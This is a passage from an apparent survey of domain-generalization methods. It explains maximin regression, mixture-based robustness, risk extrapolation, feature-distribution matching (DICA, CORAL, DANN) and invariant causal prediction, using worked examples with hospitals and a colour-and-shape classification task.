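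Suppose two uncorrelated inputs each have variance 1, and the sources have coefficients $b_1 = (1, 3)$ and $b_2 = (1, -1)$. With equal amounts of data, pooled training gives the average coefficients, $(1, 1)$. These explain a variance of 6 in source 1 but $-2$ in source 2, where always predicting the mean outcome would be better. The hull is the line segment between $b_1$ and $b_2$, and its nearest point to the origin is $(1, 0)$, with weights of 1/4 and 3/4. These coefficients drop the second input, whose effect changes sign, and explain a variance of 1 in both sources. The average explained variance is therefore 1, compared with 2 for pooled training.

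The solution depends on the choice of score. Minimising the worst squared error, as group DRO does, would also give $(1, 1)$ if both sources were equally noisy, because that point is equally far from $b_1$ and $b_2$. If the labels in source 1 had extra noise of variance 10, the solution would move to $(1, 2.25)$, even though the relation between inputs and labels had not changed. Explained variance subtracts out the noise, as does regret, which is the gap between a predictor's error and the best achievable error in the same domain. However, Wang and colleagues show that minimising the worst regret becomes NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known, once the learner adds general prior knowledge about the weights.

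In *Magging*, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2014) turn the geometry into a simple procedure. They fit a regression to each source separately, then average the fitted models using the non-negative weights, summing to one, that make the combined predictions as small as possible. An effect that every source shares survives any such averaging, whereas effects with opposite signs cancel. They also point out that an additional source can only leave the maximin effect where it is or move it closer to zero. In the example, a source at $(1, 100)$ would not change the maximin effect but would move the pooled answer far away. The same property lets a single source remove every effect, since one at $(-1, 0)$ would put the origin inside the hull and the learner would predict the average for everyone.

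Meinshausen and Bühlmann forecast the next minute's change in the euro–dollar exchange rate from the previous five minutes of twelve prices. An ordinary least-squares fit estimated 60 coefficients from more than half a million training observations. It did well early in the training period, but less well as the period went on, and much worse on later data. The maximin fit, which used three consecutive blocks of the training data as its sources, performed more evenly, and its results on the later data were similar to those in training.

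Guo's version replaces $\Sigma$ with the covariance of the test inputs. A variable generally keeps a clear effect only if its coefficients have the same sign in all sources and none is close to zero. Guo uses this to look for genes with stable effects on the growth of yeast colonies in different media. Some genetic variants that mattered in one medium had no significant maximin effect, as happens when a variant's effect is reversed or almost absent in other media.

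Statistical significance is harder to judge than usual. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015) derived confidence regions for large samples in *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*. Guo shows that the estimates need not follow a normal distribution even in large samples, partly because the weights cannot be negative. In simulations, intervals based on a normal distribution contained the true value too rarely.

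Wang and colleagues extend the recipe to any kind of regression model, including random forests and neural networks. If $f_k$ is the model for source $k$, the robust predictor is $\sum_k q_k f_k$, with weights that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P^*}\Big[\Big(\sum_k q_k f_k(X)\Big)^2\Big].$$

This is again a fixed average of the source predictors, the form that failed in the example with inputs $a$ and $b$, where each predictor was right only on its own source's inputs. Here each $f_k$ has to describe its source's label rule across all the test inputs, including kinds of patient that are rare or absent in that source, and we cannot confirm from the source data that it does.

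Guarding against every set of weights can also be too cautious, so Wang and colleagues let the user restrict the weights to a region around a prior guess. Zhan, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adaptation Optimized for Robustness in Mixture Populations*, instead get the guess from data. They want to predict genetic risk for people of mixed ancestry, but more than 90% of participants in the UK Biobank are of European descent. Their method finds the mixture of source inputs that best matches the unlabelled test inputs, uses it to estimate the test domain's label rule, and then trains for the worst case in a set around that estimate. The method starts from the full mixture assumption, so the weights on the label rules vary with the input, as that assumption implies, and the worst-case step protects against moderate departures from it.

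None of this helps with the colour-and-shape example. When colour and shape disagree, the label that colour indicates is the more likely one in both sources but has a probability of only 4% in the test domain, and no average of the sources can produce that probability. If the two labels, colours and shapes are coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the regression coefficients for shape and colour are 0.21 and 0.71 in source 1, and 0.35 and 0.49 in source 2. The maximin effect is source 2's regression, which still predicts the label that colour indicates whenever the two conflict, because colour has a positive effect in both sources. In the variant where a selection step reverses the colours, however, the label rule is the same in every domain, so the assumption holds even though the test domain is far outside the hull.

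### A version for classification

Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to neural-network classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They first train one network on all the source data, then fit a simple classifier for each source on the network's internal features. A weighted average of these classifiers gives provisional label probabilities for the unlabelled test images. Training then repeats three steps. The algorithm shifts each test image's features slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moves weight towards the source classifiers with which the model disagrees most, and updates the model to reduce the resulting loss. Two settings limit how far the features and the weights can move.

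The gains were large when test images were scarce. With ten unlabelled MNIST images per digit and labelled training data from Street View house numbers, the best existing method reached 66.8% accuracy, and combining it with the new method raised accuracy to 91.3%. Kim and colleagues also used three datasets with a misleading attribute, training on labelled images from three of the four groups in each and testing on the smallest group. Waterbirds on land, for example, appeared in training only as unlabelled images.

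| Accuracy on the held-out group | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Kim and colleagues | The same, tuned without test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 48.4% | 61.4% | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| CelebA | 35.5% | 63.0% | 85.0% | 76.0% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.9% | 3.4% | 7.5% | 4.9% |

The pattern fits the assumption. A picture of a waterbird shows a waterbird whatever the background, so the relationship between the whole image and its label is the same in every group. In Colored MNIST that relationship changes, and the 7.5% accuracy is far worse than guessing.

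Kim and colleagues needed ten labelled test images per class to choose the settings that gave the better figures. Despite the paper's title, every experiment had a single source, from which they drew ten random subsamples, each a fifth of its size, and treated these as separate sources. The subsamples have nearly the same label rule, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method would combine data from ten hospitals that really differ.

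### Hidden components

The hospitals in a training set may not be the natural ingredients of a mixture. Suppose that tissue slides come in dark and light stains, and that dark slides make up between 60% and 80% of each source hospital's collection. A new hospital with 20% dark slides is outside the hull of the hospitals but inside the hull of the two stains. Föll, Dubatovka and colleagues (2022), in *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization*, assume that every domain, past or future, has the form

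$$P = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \alpha_j E_j, \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{M}\alpha_j = 1,$$

where the elementary distributions $E_j$ are the same everywhere and only the proportions $\alpha_j$ change. Nobody observes the $E_j$ or knows the proportions.

With enough components the assumption is always true, since any dataset is a mixture of its individual examples. It is informative only if there are few components and the sources contain enough examples of each to learn from. Föll and colleagues show that the best predictor for any such domain is Pareto-optimal across the components, meaning that no other predictor does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. This condition can still leave quite different predictors to choose from. In the colour-and-shape example, if the images where colour agrees with the label form one component and the rest form the other, the colour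 rule, its reverse and the shape rule are all Pareto-optimal.

Föll and colleagues add a layer of Gated Domain Units to a neural network. Each unit has its own small predictor and a set of learned vectors that stand in for a sample from one component. For a new image, the layer measures how similar the image's features are to each unit's vectors, converts the similarities into weights, and uses them to average the units' predictions. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty that is small when a weighted combination of the units' vectors can reproduce the features of the training images. The procedure needs no domain labels. To choose the number of units, they cluster the training features and look for the number of groups that form naturally.

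They tested the layer on five collections of digit images, holding out each in turn. On top of pre-trained features, it averaged 86.4% accuracy, against 81.7% for pooled training and 82.4% for an ensemble of ordinary networks, so having several predictors explains little of the gain. The largest improvement was on Street View house numbers, from 70.2% to 79.7%. On WILDS, a benchmark of more realistic shifts such as new hospitals and new camera locations, the layer consistently outperformed pooled training across eight datasets but did not beat LISA, the strongest of the other methods.

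Matsuura and Harada (2020), in *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains*, also look for hidden domains. They cluster images by style, using the means and standard deviations of a network's early-layer activations, and then train the network so that its later features do not reveal which cluster an image came from. This method averaged 81.8% accuracy on PACS, against 78.7% for their own pooled training, although other papers got up to 79.6% from pooled training with the same kind of network. On VLCS, whose domains are all photographs, the gain was only half a percentage point. With a smaller network on PACS, the inferred domains did slightly better than the human labels, at 74.4% against 74.1%. The official domain labels are evidently not essential, at least when the domains differ visibly in style.

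In principle, a learner could use hidden components to solve the colour-and-shape example. Colour and shape indicate the same label in 75% of the images where colour agrees with the label and in 25% of the others. They indicate the same label in 30% of the unlabelled test images, so colour must agree with the label in 10% of those images. A learner that knew the two components could work this out and predict the reverse of colour, with an error of 10%. However, this requires a collection of test images. When Gated Domain Units process images one at a time, they give the same image the same prediction whichever domain it came from. Föll and colleagues also describe a version that computes weights for a whole batch, which at least makes the inference possible.

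### Weights below zero

If there are only two components, every domain lies on one straight line, and any two different sources determine it. The test domain in the colour-and-shape example lies on this line beyond source 2, at $-7$ times source 1 plus 8 times source 2. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) proposes training for such domains by letting the weights on the sources fall to some minimum $-a$. The weights must still sum to one, so the test domain can differ from the sources only in directions in which the sources already differ from one another.

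The minimax form of risk extrapolation, MM-REx, minimises the largest weighted risk:

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_k\lambda_k=1\\ \lambda_k\ge -a}} \sum_{k=1}^K \lambda_k R_{P^k}(f) = (1+Ka)\max_k R_{P^k}(f) - a\sum_{k=1}^K R_{P^k}(f).$$

The worst case puts weight $-a$ on every source except the hardest. Setting $a=0$ recovers ordinary worst-case training, and a very large $a$ forces the risks to be nearly equal. Krueger and colleagues found a second form, V-REx, simpler and more stable. It minimises

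$$\sum_{k=1}^K R_{P^k}(f) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_{P^1}(f),\dots,R_{P^K}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is now a number that sets the strength of the penalty. Both forms can make a model worse on the easy sources for the sake of evenness.

The colour rule misclassifies 10% of source 1 and 20% of source 2, so its worst extrapolated risk is $(1+2a)\times0.2 - a\times0.3 = 0.2 + 0.1a$. The shape rule's risk is 0.25 whatever the weights. Shape therefore has the lower worst-case risk once $a$ exceeds 0.5, well below the $a=7$ needed for the set of weights to reach the true test domain. Under V-REx, shape scores better than colour once $\beta$ exceeds 80. The method assumes that because colour's reliability dropped from 90% to 80% between the sources, it could drop further. If colour had agreed with the label 90% of the time in both sources, no amount of extrapolation would have increased its risk.

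Some extrapolated "domains" cannot exist. If a kind of image makes up 10% of one source and 30% of another, weights of 2 on the first and $-1$ on the second give it a probability of $-10\%$. The training objective is still well defined, since it only combines risks, but minimising it may protect the model against impossible populations.

Risks can also differ because some domains have noisier data than others. Suppose a sound diagnostic rule errs on 10% of patients at a hospital with careful records and on 30% at a hospital with sloppy ones. Risk extrapolation penalises the rule for the difference and may select one that does badly at both. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this, and the method performed poorly in their simulations when the noise varied between domains. They prove that equalising risks leads a linear model to the true causes of the label, but the proof excludes cases where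 the noise varies. It also requires that the inputs include all the causes and that the domains contain three different interventions on each input variable.

On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the reversed test domain and MM-REx 66.1%, compared with 17.1% for pooled training and 22.3% for worst-case training without extrapolation. A network given no colour information reached 73.0%. These figures depend on settings tuned on the test domain. When Krueger and colleagues chose settings from source data alone, V-REx averaged 70.6% across Colored MNIST, VLCS, PACS and OfficeHome, and pooled training averaged 70.7%. Even if the argument for extrapolation is right, it may be of little use to someone who cannot tell how far to extrapolate.

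### A repeated game

Rosenfeld and colleagues doubt that a single worst case is the right way to study extrapolation. Even with negative weights, the worst case is at a corner of the allowed region, so the one-shot problem does not show why extrapolation should be any harder. They study a repeated game instead. In round $t$, the learner chooses a predictor $f_t$, an adversary chooses weights that define a domain $P_t$, and the learner incurs the risk of $f_t$ on that domain. The learner then sees the domain and can update. After $T$ rounds, the learner's regret is

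$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_{P_t}(f_t) - \min_{f}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_{P_t}(f),$$

the extra loss compared with the best single predictor in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average extra loss per round shrinks to nothing.

With non-negative weights, an adversary can force regret of at least

$$\frac{g^2\sigma_{\min}}{16\,\sigma_{\max}^2}\log T.$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ bound the curvature of the risks as functions of the model's parameters, and $g$ is the loss steepness that the adversary can guarantee whatever the learner plays. The regret of pooled training on all the domains seen so far also grows like $\log T$. No algorithm can improve on that rate, even if it knows all the sources in advance, so pooled training is minimax-optimal in this sense. If one predictor is best for every source, $g$ is zero and so is the bound.

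Negative weights make the game much harder. A sum of convex functions is convex and easy to minimise, but the difference of two convex functions can have many local minima. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that an adversary who reacts to the learner's choices can then force regret that grows linearly in $T$. Even if the adversary must fix the whole sequence in advance, achieving sublinear regret is NP-hard. Their hardness proof constructs two easily minimised risks whose weighted difference encodes the maximum independent set problem, which is to find the largest set of vertices in a graph with no two connected.

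The statistical difficulty increases less. Given unlimited computing power, the best achievable regret against a fixed sequence grows like $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $\log T$. Pooled training achieves this rate when it adds a random term to the total risk before minimising it.

These theorems compare rates of growth over a long sequence for a learner who gets labels after every round, so they do not show that pooled training is unbeatable in a new domain. The colour-and-shape example illustrates the difference, though its 0-1 loss does not meet the theorems' conditions. If the learner has seen both sources and then meets the test domain repeatedly, pooled training errs on 90% of images the first time. Once that domain joins the pool, colour agrees with the label 60% of the time on average, so the learner switches to shape, and after nine rounds it switches to the reverse of colour. A hospital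 that can use a model only once, without feedback, would get the first-round error rate of 90%. Risk extrapolation would have picked the shape rule from the start, and the theorems do not show which method does better on that first encounter.

The proofs also assume strongly convex risks, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Deep networks do not satisfy this assumption. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the gap between $\log T$ and $\sqrt{T}$ might disappear for losses that are merely convex. Since pooled training is optimal in their game but often fails in practice, they conclude that reweighting the sources may be a suitable model of shifts between known subpopulations but is probably the wrong model of a new domain. They leave open what a better model of extrapolation would be.

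## Matching feature distributions across domains

Tissue slides from two hospitals may differ in stain colour while the cells look alike. A network that measured only cell shape would produce similar features for both hospitals, and probably for a third with a new stain, even though the third hospital's slides are outside the hull of the first two. Many methods therefore look for a representation $\phi(X)$ that has the same distribution in every source, and train one classifier on it. According to Zhou and colleagues, the reasoning is that features that do not change between the sources should not change in a new domain either.

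The classifier also works in the test domain if the features have the same distribution there as in the source domains, and if each feature value has the same label probabilities. Matching feature distributions across the source domains does not guarantee either condition.

### Invariant components from kernels

Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf proposed the first of these methods, domain-invariant component analysis (DICA), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are and corresponds to an inner product between long feature vectors. Let $\mu_k$ be the average feature vector in source $k$ and $\bar\mu$ the average of these over the sources. The distributional variance is

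$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \lVert \mu_k-\bar\mu\rVert^2 .$$

If the only feature were age, and patients averaged 40 years in one hospital and 60 in the other, the distributional variance would be 100. It would reflect only the difference in average age. With a suitable kernel, the average vector determines the whole distribution, so the variance is zero only if all the sources have the same input distribution.

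DICA has four steps:

1. Compute a matrix $G$ of similarities between all $n$ training inputs and a matrix $L$ of similarities between their labels.
2. Find a few directions in feature space along which the labels differ a lot and the domains differ little.
3. Project the training inputs onto these directions and train an ordinary classifier on the result.
4. Project each new input in the same way, using its similarities to the training inputs, and classify it.

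The second step solves

$$\max_B \frac{\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big(B^\top L(L+n\varepsilon I)^{-1}G^2B\big)}{\mathrm{tr}\big(B^\top GQG\,B + B^\top G\,B\big)},$$

where each column of $B$ describes one direction. The numerator is large when the average input varies strongly with the label, and $\varepsilon$ smooths this estimate. In the denominator, the fixed matrix $Q$ makes the first term equal to the distributional variance after projection, while the second term penalises complicated projections. The solution comes from a single eigenvalue problem.

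Muandet and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between training error and expected error in a new domain, and the bound grows with the distributional variance. Their experiments show small gains. They trained a classifier on blood cells from 10 transplant patients and tested it on 20 others. With 1,000 cells per patient, DICA raised accuracy from 93.6% to 94.2%, but with 100 cells, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 91.4%. They also predicted a clinician's score for Parkinson's symptoms from voice recordings. The typical error fell from 9.58 to 8.40 points, but most of that improvement did not come from matching, because kernel principal component analysis, which reduces the number of features without using labels or domains, alone lowered the error to 8.54.

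### Matching covariances

Correlation alignment, or CORAL, is a penalty for neural networks. *Deep CORAL* (2016) introduced the network version for domain adaptation, where it compares one labelled source with unlabelled test data. With several sources, the penalty covers every pair of them, as in Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Domain-invariant Feature Exploration for Domain Generalization*. The network minimises

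$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K R_{P^k}(f) + \beta\,\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert C_i-C_j\rVert_F^2,$$

where $C_k$ is the covariance matrix of the features in source $k$, the squared norm adds up the squared differences between the entries of two matrices, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At each training step, the algorithm takes a batch from every source, computes the covariances of the features, and adjusts the network to reduce the sum.

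A network could make the covariance penalty zero by giving every image the same features. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) stresses training on the penalty and the prediction loss together, because the penalty alone may produce useless features and the prediction loss alone is likely to overfit the source. Even when two sets of features have the same covariances, their means or the shapes of their distributions can differ.

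### Training against a domain classifier

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) learns what to match instead of using a fixed statistic. It has an encoder $\phi$ that produces features, a label classifier $h$, and a domain classifier $D$ that tries to tell from the features which source an example came from. The objective is

$$\min_{\phi,\,h}\;\max_{D}\;\; \mathcal L_{\text{label}}(h,\phi)-\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{domain}}(D,\phi).$$

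Training alternates between the parts:

1. Take a batch from each source and compute its features.
2. Update $D$ to identify the sources more accurately.
3. Update $h$ to predict the labels more accurately.
4. Update $\phi$ to make the labels easier to predict and the sources harder to identify.

If the training succeeds, $D$ does no better than chance. A common shortcut, gradient reversal, performs all the updates in one pass by flipping the sign of the domain classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, found that this shortcut worked only with carefully chosen settings. Their own version alternates the updates and uses one domain classifier per source to separate that source from the others.

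### Matching with and without labels

DICA, CORAL and DANN match $P(\phi(X))$, the distribution of the features over all examples. An adversarial method by Li and co-workers instead matches $P(\phi(X)\mid Y)$, the distribution of the features among examples with the same label. It uses a separate domain classifier for each class.

Zhou and colleagues relate the choice of which distribution to match to causation. If the inputs cause the label, as age and smoking affect the risk of disease, covariate shift is plausible and matching $P(\phi(X))$ is reasonable. If the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, a change in the distribution of the inputs will usually also change the probability of each label given the inputs. Some methods then match feature distributions within each label and assume that the label proportions stay the same.

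The choice matters a great deal in the colour-and-shape example. The two labels are equally common, so each colour and each shape appears in half of the images in every domain, including the test domain. The joint distribution of colour and shape differs between the sources, because the two features indicate the same label in 70% of images in source 1 and 65% in source 2. A domain classifier given both features is right 52.5% of the time if it guesses source 1 when they agree and source 2 otherwise. The encoder can remove this small difference by dropping either feature. Dropping shape does not raise the source error, since the best pooled rule follows colour anyway, whereas dropping colour raises it from 15% to 25%. Matching $P(\phi(X))$ therefore keeps colour and discards shape, and the classifier errs on 90% of test images even though the features match perfectly in all three domains.

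Matching within each label has the opposite effect. Among images with the first label, colour indicates that label 90% of the time in source 1 and 80% in source 2, so its distribution differs between the sources. Shape indicates the label 75% of the time in both. No other informative summary of the two features matches, so the encoder has to keep only shape, and the test error is 25%. As with risk extrapolation, this works only because colour's reliability differs between the sources.

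If every domain has the same label proportions, then by Bayes' rule, matching the feature distributions within each label also makes the probability of each label given the features the same in every matched domain. The shared classifier is then right for all of them, which connects conditional matching to methods for finding an invariant prediction rule.

### A bound on the test risk

Albuquerque and colleagues give the best-known theoretical argument for matching. They measure the divergence between two distributions by twice the largest gap in the probabilities they give to any region where two predictors disagree. In the form used by Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, the bound is

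$$R_{P^*}(f)\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^K\lambda_k R_{P^k}(f)\;+\;\frac{\rho+\gamma}{2}\;+\;r .$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ are those of the mixture of sources closest to the test domain, so the first term is a weighted average of the source risks. The largest divergence between any two sources is $\rho$. The divergence between the test domain and the closest mixture is $\gamma$, which is zero when the test domain is inside the hull. The smallest total risk that a single predictor can achieve on the closest mixture and the test domain is $r$.

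Training can reduce the source risks, and it can reduce $\rho$ by making the sources hard to tell apart, but $\gamma$ and $r$ cannot be observed during training. According to *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), reducing $\gamma$ requires diverse source data or strong augmentation (altered copies of the training examples). Estimating $r$ requires test labels, and the encoder can increase $r$ by discarding useful features.

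In the colour-and-shape example, matching leaves only colour, so $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are both zero. With equal weights the source risk is 15%, so every term except $r$ is low. But $r$ is 95%, because the best shared predictor on colour alone is the reverse of the colour rule, which has an error of 85% on the sources and 10% on the test domain. Before matching, the shape rule gave an $r$ of 50%. The encoder nearly doubled $r$ by discarding shape, and the learner cannot detect this from any quantity it can monitor.

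In the original version of the bound, the last term is instead the gap between the label rules of the sources and the test domain. Albuquerque and colleagues point out that this gap is zero under covariate shift. But covariate shift in the images does not guarantee covariate shift in the features. For example, in the colour-and-shape variant with pure covariate shift, the label probabilities given colour alone still reverse.

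Reducing $\rho$ is also less useful than the bound suggests. For a test distribution inside the hull, the test risk is at most the largest source risk, with no divergence term. If the sources share a label rule, a small $\rho$ adds only that their risks are similar. The better reason to match sources is the hope that this also reduces $\gamma$, so that domains outside the hull in image space fall inside it in feature space.

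### Different label proportions

Matching $P(\phi(X))$ across domains makes some errors unavoidable when label frequencies differ between domains. Suppose that half of the patients at one hospital have influenza and a tenth of those at another do. If the features have the same distribution at both, any classifier that uses only them predicts influenza for the same fraction $q$ of patients at both. Its error rate is at least $|q-0.5|$ at the first hospital and $|q-0.1|$ at the second, so the two error rates add up to at least 40%. This is true even if the original symptoms are enough to diagnose every patient correctly.

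*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general lower bound of this kind on the combined error in two domains. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) emphasises that the bound applies to any algorithm and rises as the features match more closely. Both papers concern a source domain and a test domain, but the same calculation applies to two source domains. In that case, the learner has labels for both domains and can compare the label proportions before deciding whether to match features.

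Conditional matching avoids this problem because influenza has the same symptoms at both hospitals. The classifier may still need adjusting for the new proportions.

*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (Cao, Liu and Chen, 2026) extends the theory to domains with imbalanced classes. In its hypothetical example, pneumonia is common at one hospital, while most patients at another have an enlarged heart. Matching the overall features could pair images of one condition with images of the other. The paper's bound adds terms for differences in the label probabilities given an input and for the share of examples close to a decision boundary.

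The method matches the average prediction for each class across domains, rather than matching $P(\phi(X))$, so that common classes do not dominate the matching. It also pushes the predictions for each example away from those for easily confused examples of other classes, and gives extra weight to hard examples within a class.

On a version of OfficeHome where class imbalance differed between domains, the method reached 55.7% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for pooled training. On the classes with the fewest examples, it reached 47.6%, compared with 42.9%. Removing the part that pushes classes apart reduced overall accuracy more than removing the part that matches average predictions, to 51.7% and 53.4% respectively.

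On a mildly imbalanced version of PACS, CORAL and DANN both reached 82.8%, slightly above the 82.2% for pooled training, while the new method reached 85.7%. Ordinary matching therefore did not reduce accuracy here, as the theory might suggest it would. The lower bound is severe only when the features match closely, and a weak matching penalty may leave them different enough for the classifier to work.

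### Whether the match carries over

Albuquerque and colleagues tested whether matching the sources also brings the test domain closer to them. They trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of PACS domains using a network's features. After adversarial training, most pairs of sources were harder to distinguish than after pooled training, except when photographs were the test domain. In most cases the unseen test domain also became harder to distinguish from the sources. This supports the idea that matching reduces $\gamma$, at least for changes of image style.

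The accuracy gains were less certain. On PACS, adversarial training reached 73.6% and pooled training 71.6%, but both figures come from stopping training where test accuracy was highest. In another comparison, the adversarial method reached 73.5% when test accuracy determined the stopping point, but only 65.6% when source accuracy did. With a larger network, the drop was much smaller, from 83.3% to 81.1%. The method also recognised emotional states from a new person's brain recordings more accurately than pooled training (55.8% versus 52.0%), with the stopping point chosen on source data.

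Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, examined where such methods go wrong. They used labels from an unseen domain to diagnose a trained network by comparing four error rates:

1. The network's error on the training domains.
2. The error on the unseen domain of the best linear classifier for that domain, using the network's features.
3. The error on the unseen domain of the best single classifier for the training and unseen domains together.
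4. The network's actual error on the unseen domain.

A jump between the first two error rates means the features no longer separate the classes. A jump between the second and third means the features still separate them, but no single classifier suits all the domains. A jump between the third and fourth means a good shared classifier exists, but training did not find it. For the colour-only features in the colour-and-shape example, the four error rates are 15%, 10%, 90% and 90%. Colour is still informative in the test domain, but the best single classifier for all three domains links colours to the wrong classes there.

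Galstyan and colleagues first used a version of Colored MNIST in which each digit has its own colour within a domain and every domain has new colours. With nearly every method, including pooled training, the features of the training domains became indistinguishable, but those of the unseen domain were still easy to tell apart from them, and the error on the unseen domain was usually above 80%. The exception was a method that penalises any statistical dependence between features and domain among examples with the same label. At the right strength, the penalty also matched the unseen domain's features to those of the training domains and reduced the unseen-domain error to 9%, the same as on the training domains. A stronger penalty made the features collapse and raised the training error.

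The second dataset, Camelyon17, has 450,000 image patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Here the match did carry over to unseen hospitals, which were about as hard to distinguish as the training hospitals. But closer matching was not associated with lower error. For the networks that performed well, the largest source of error was that their features no longer separated tumour from healthy tissue in the new hospital. During training, the features of different hospitals became more alike, while those of the unseen hospitals became less useful. This happened even with pooled training, which has no matching penalty.

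Galstyan and colleagues then took a network pretrained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, froze its features, and trained only a linear classifier on top. These features made the hospitals easy to tell apart, yet the error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch on the pooled data. Matched features are evidently not necessary for good performance in a new hospital. The comparison cannot show that matching caused the higher error, because the two networks also differed in design and pretraining. Galstyan and colleagues say the causal link is unclear.

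## Finding a prediction rule that holds in every domain

If one hospital treats many smokers and another treats few, a method that matches feature distributions has to discard information about smoking, even though smoking may predict lung disease in the same way at both. A less restrictive approach lets the feature distribution vary between domains and requires only that the label depend on the features in the same way in every domain.

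The main reason to expect such a rule comes from causal inference, which describes each domain with a structural equation model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. Domains differ by interventions, which replace one or more of the equations. For example, smoking may cause lung disease, and lung disease may lead a doctor to prescribe an inhaler. A tobacco tax changes how much people smoke, and a new guideline changes who gets an inhaler, but neither changes how likely a given amount of smoking is to cause disease. The guideline does change how likely a patient with an inhaler is to have the disease, so a model that predicts the disease from inhaler prescriptions may fail once doctors adopt the guideline.

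Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that there is a set $S$ of inputs for which, in every domain,

$$Y = g(X_S, \varepsilon),$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $X_S$, and both $g$ and the distribution of $\varepsilon$ are the same everywhere. In other words, $P(Y\mid X_S)$ does not change. They prove that in a linear model the direct causes of the label form such a set, as long as no intervention acts on the label itself. A hospital that adopted a broader definition of lung disease would violate this condition. Leaving out a direct cause can also break the invariance. If asbestos causes the disease too, the risk for a given amount of smoking depends on how many patients have worked with asbestos, which varies between hospitals.

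The assumption does not limit how the inputs are distributed, so the test domain can be far outside the hull of the sources. However, it does not determine the rule for inputs that no source contains. If no source has patients who smoke more than 20 cigarettes a day, predicting for someone who smokes 60 requires a further assumption about $g$, such as that it is linear.

A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues has one cause of the label, $X_1$, and one effect, $X_2$. The label is $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ is the label plus noise of variance 1. Both $X_1$ and the noise in the label have variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one source and 20 in the other. The best regression on both inputs gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first source, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The best regression on $X_1$ alone has a weight of 1 in both. If a test domain fixed $X_2$ at a million,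 any rule that gave it weight would make enormous errors. Without such a change, the regression on $X_1$ alone is much less accurate. Its mean squared error is 10 in the first source and 20 in the second, while the best regressions on both inputs have errors below 1.

### Testing every set of inputs

Peters and colleagues' method, invariant causal prediction, looks for sets of inputs that pass a statistical test of invariance. The faster of their two versions works as follows:

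1. Choose a subset of the inputs and fit one regression to the pooled data using only that subset.
2. Test whether the regression's errors have the same mean and variance in each source as in the rest of the data, and reject the subset if they do not.
3. Repeat this for every subset, including the empty one.
4. Return only the inputs that belong to every subset that passed.

If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant set at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that all the returned inputs belong to the true set. This is because the true set passes its test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, it contains every input common to all passing subsets. The guarantee holds however similar the sources are, but the procedure may return no inputs when they are similar. With a single source, the empty subset passes, so the procedure returns no inputs.

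Peters and colleagues applied the idea to gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the knockout experiments than in ordinary observations, so the empty subset of predictors failed the test. After conditioning on the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. The second gene is therefore a plausible cause of the first, though the procedure would return it only if every subset that passed included it.

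In the colour-and-shape example, shape passes the test, while colour fails both alone and combined with shape. The empty subset also passes, because the two labels are equally common in both sources, so the procedure returns no features. If the sources also differed in how common each shape was, the label frequencies would differ too, the empty subset would fail, and the procedure would return shape. A learner who wants predictions can instead use the most accurate subset that passes, as Rojas-Carulla and co-workers proposed, which would be shape here.

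The search also becomes impractical with many inputs, since 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets. And the test requires the noise to be the same in every source. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, the noise variance doubles between the sources, so the procedure rejects even the true cause.

### Protection against shifts of limited size

A rule that is safe under any intervention on the inputs may be needlessly inaccurate if the test domain differs only moderately from the sources. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a compromise. An anchor is a variable, such as the hospital or the year, that influences the other variables but that none of them influences. When the anchor is the domain label and all variables have an overall mean of zero, anchor regression chooses the coefficients $b$ that minimise

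$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_b - \bar r_b)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar r_b^{\,2}\big], \qquad r_b = Y - X^\top b.$$

Here $r_b$ is the prediction error for one example, and $\bar r_b$ is the average error in that example's domain. With $\gamma = 1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is pooled least squares. A larger $\gamma$ pushes the average error in every domain towards zero. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the method approaches instrumental-variables regression, a standard way to estimate causal effects. This recovers the causal coefficients if the domain affects the label only through the inputs.

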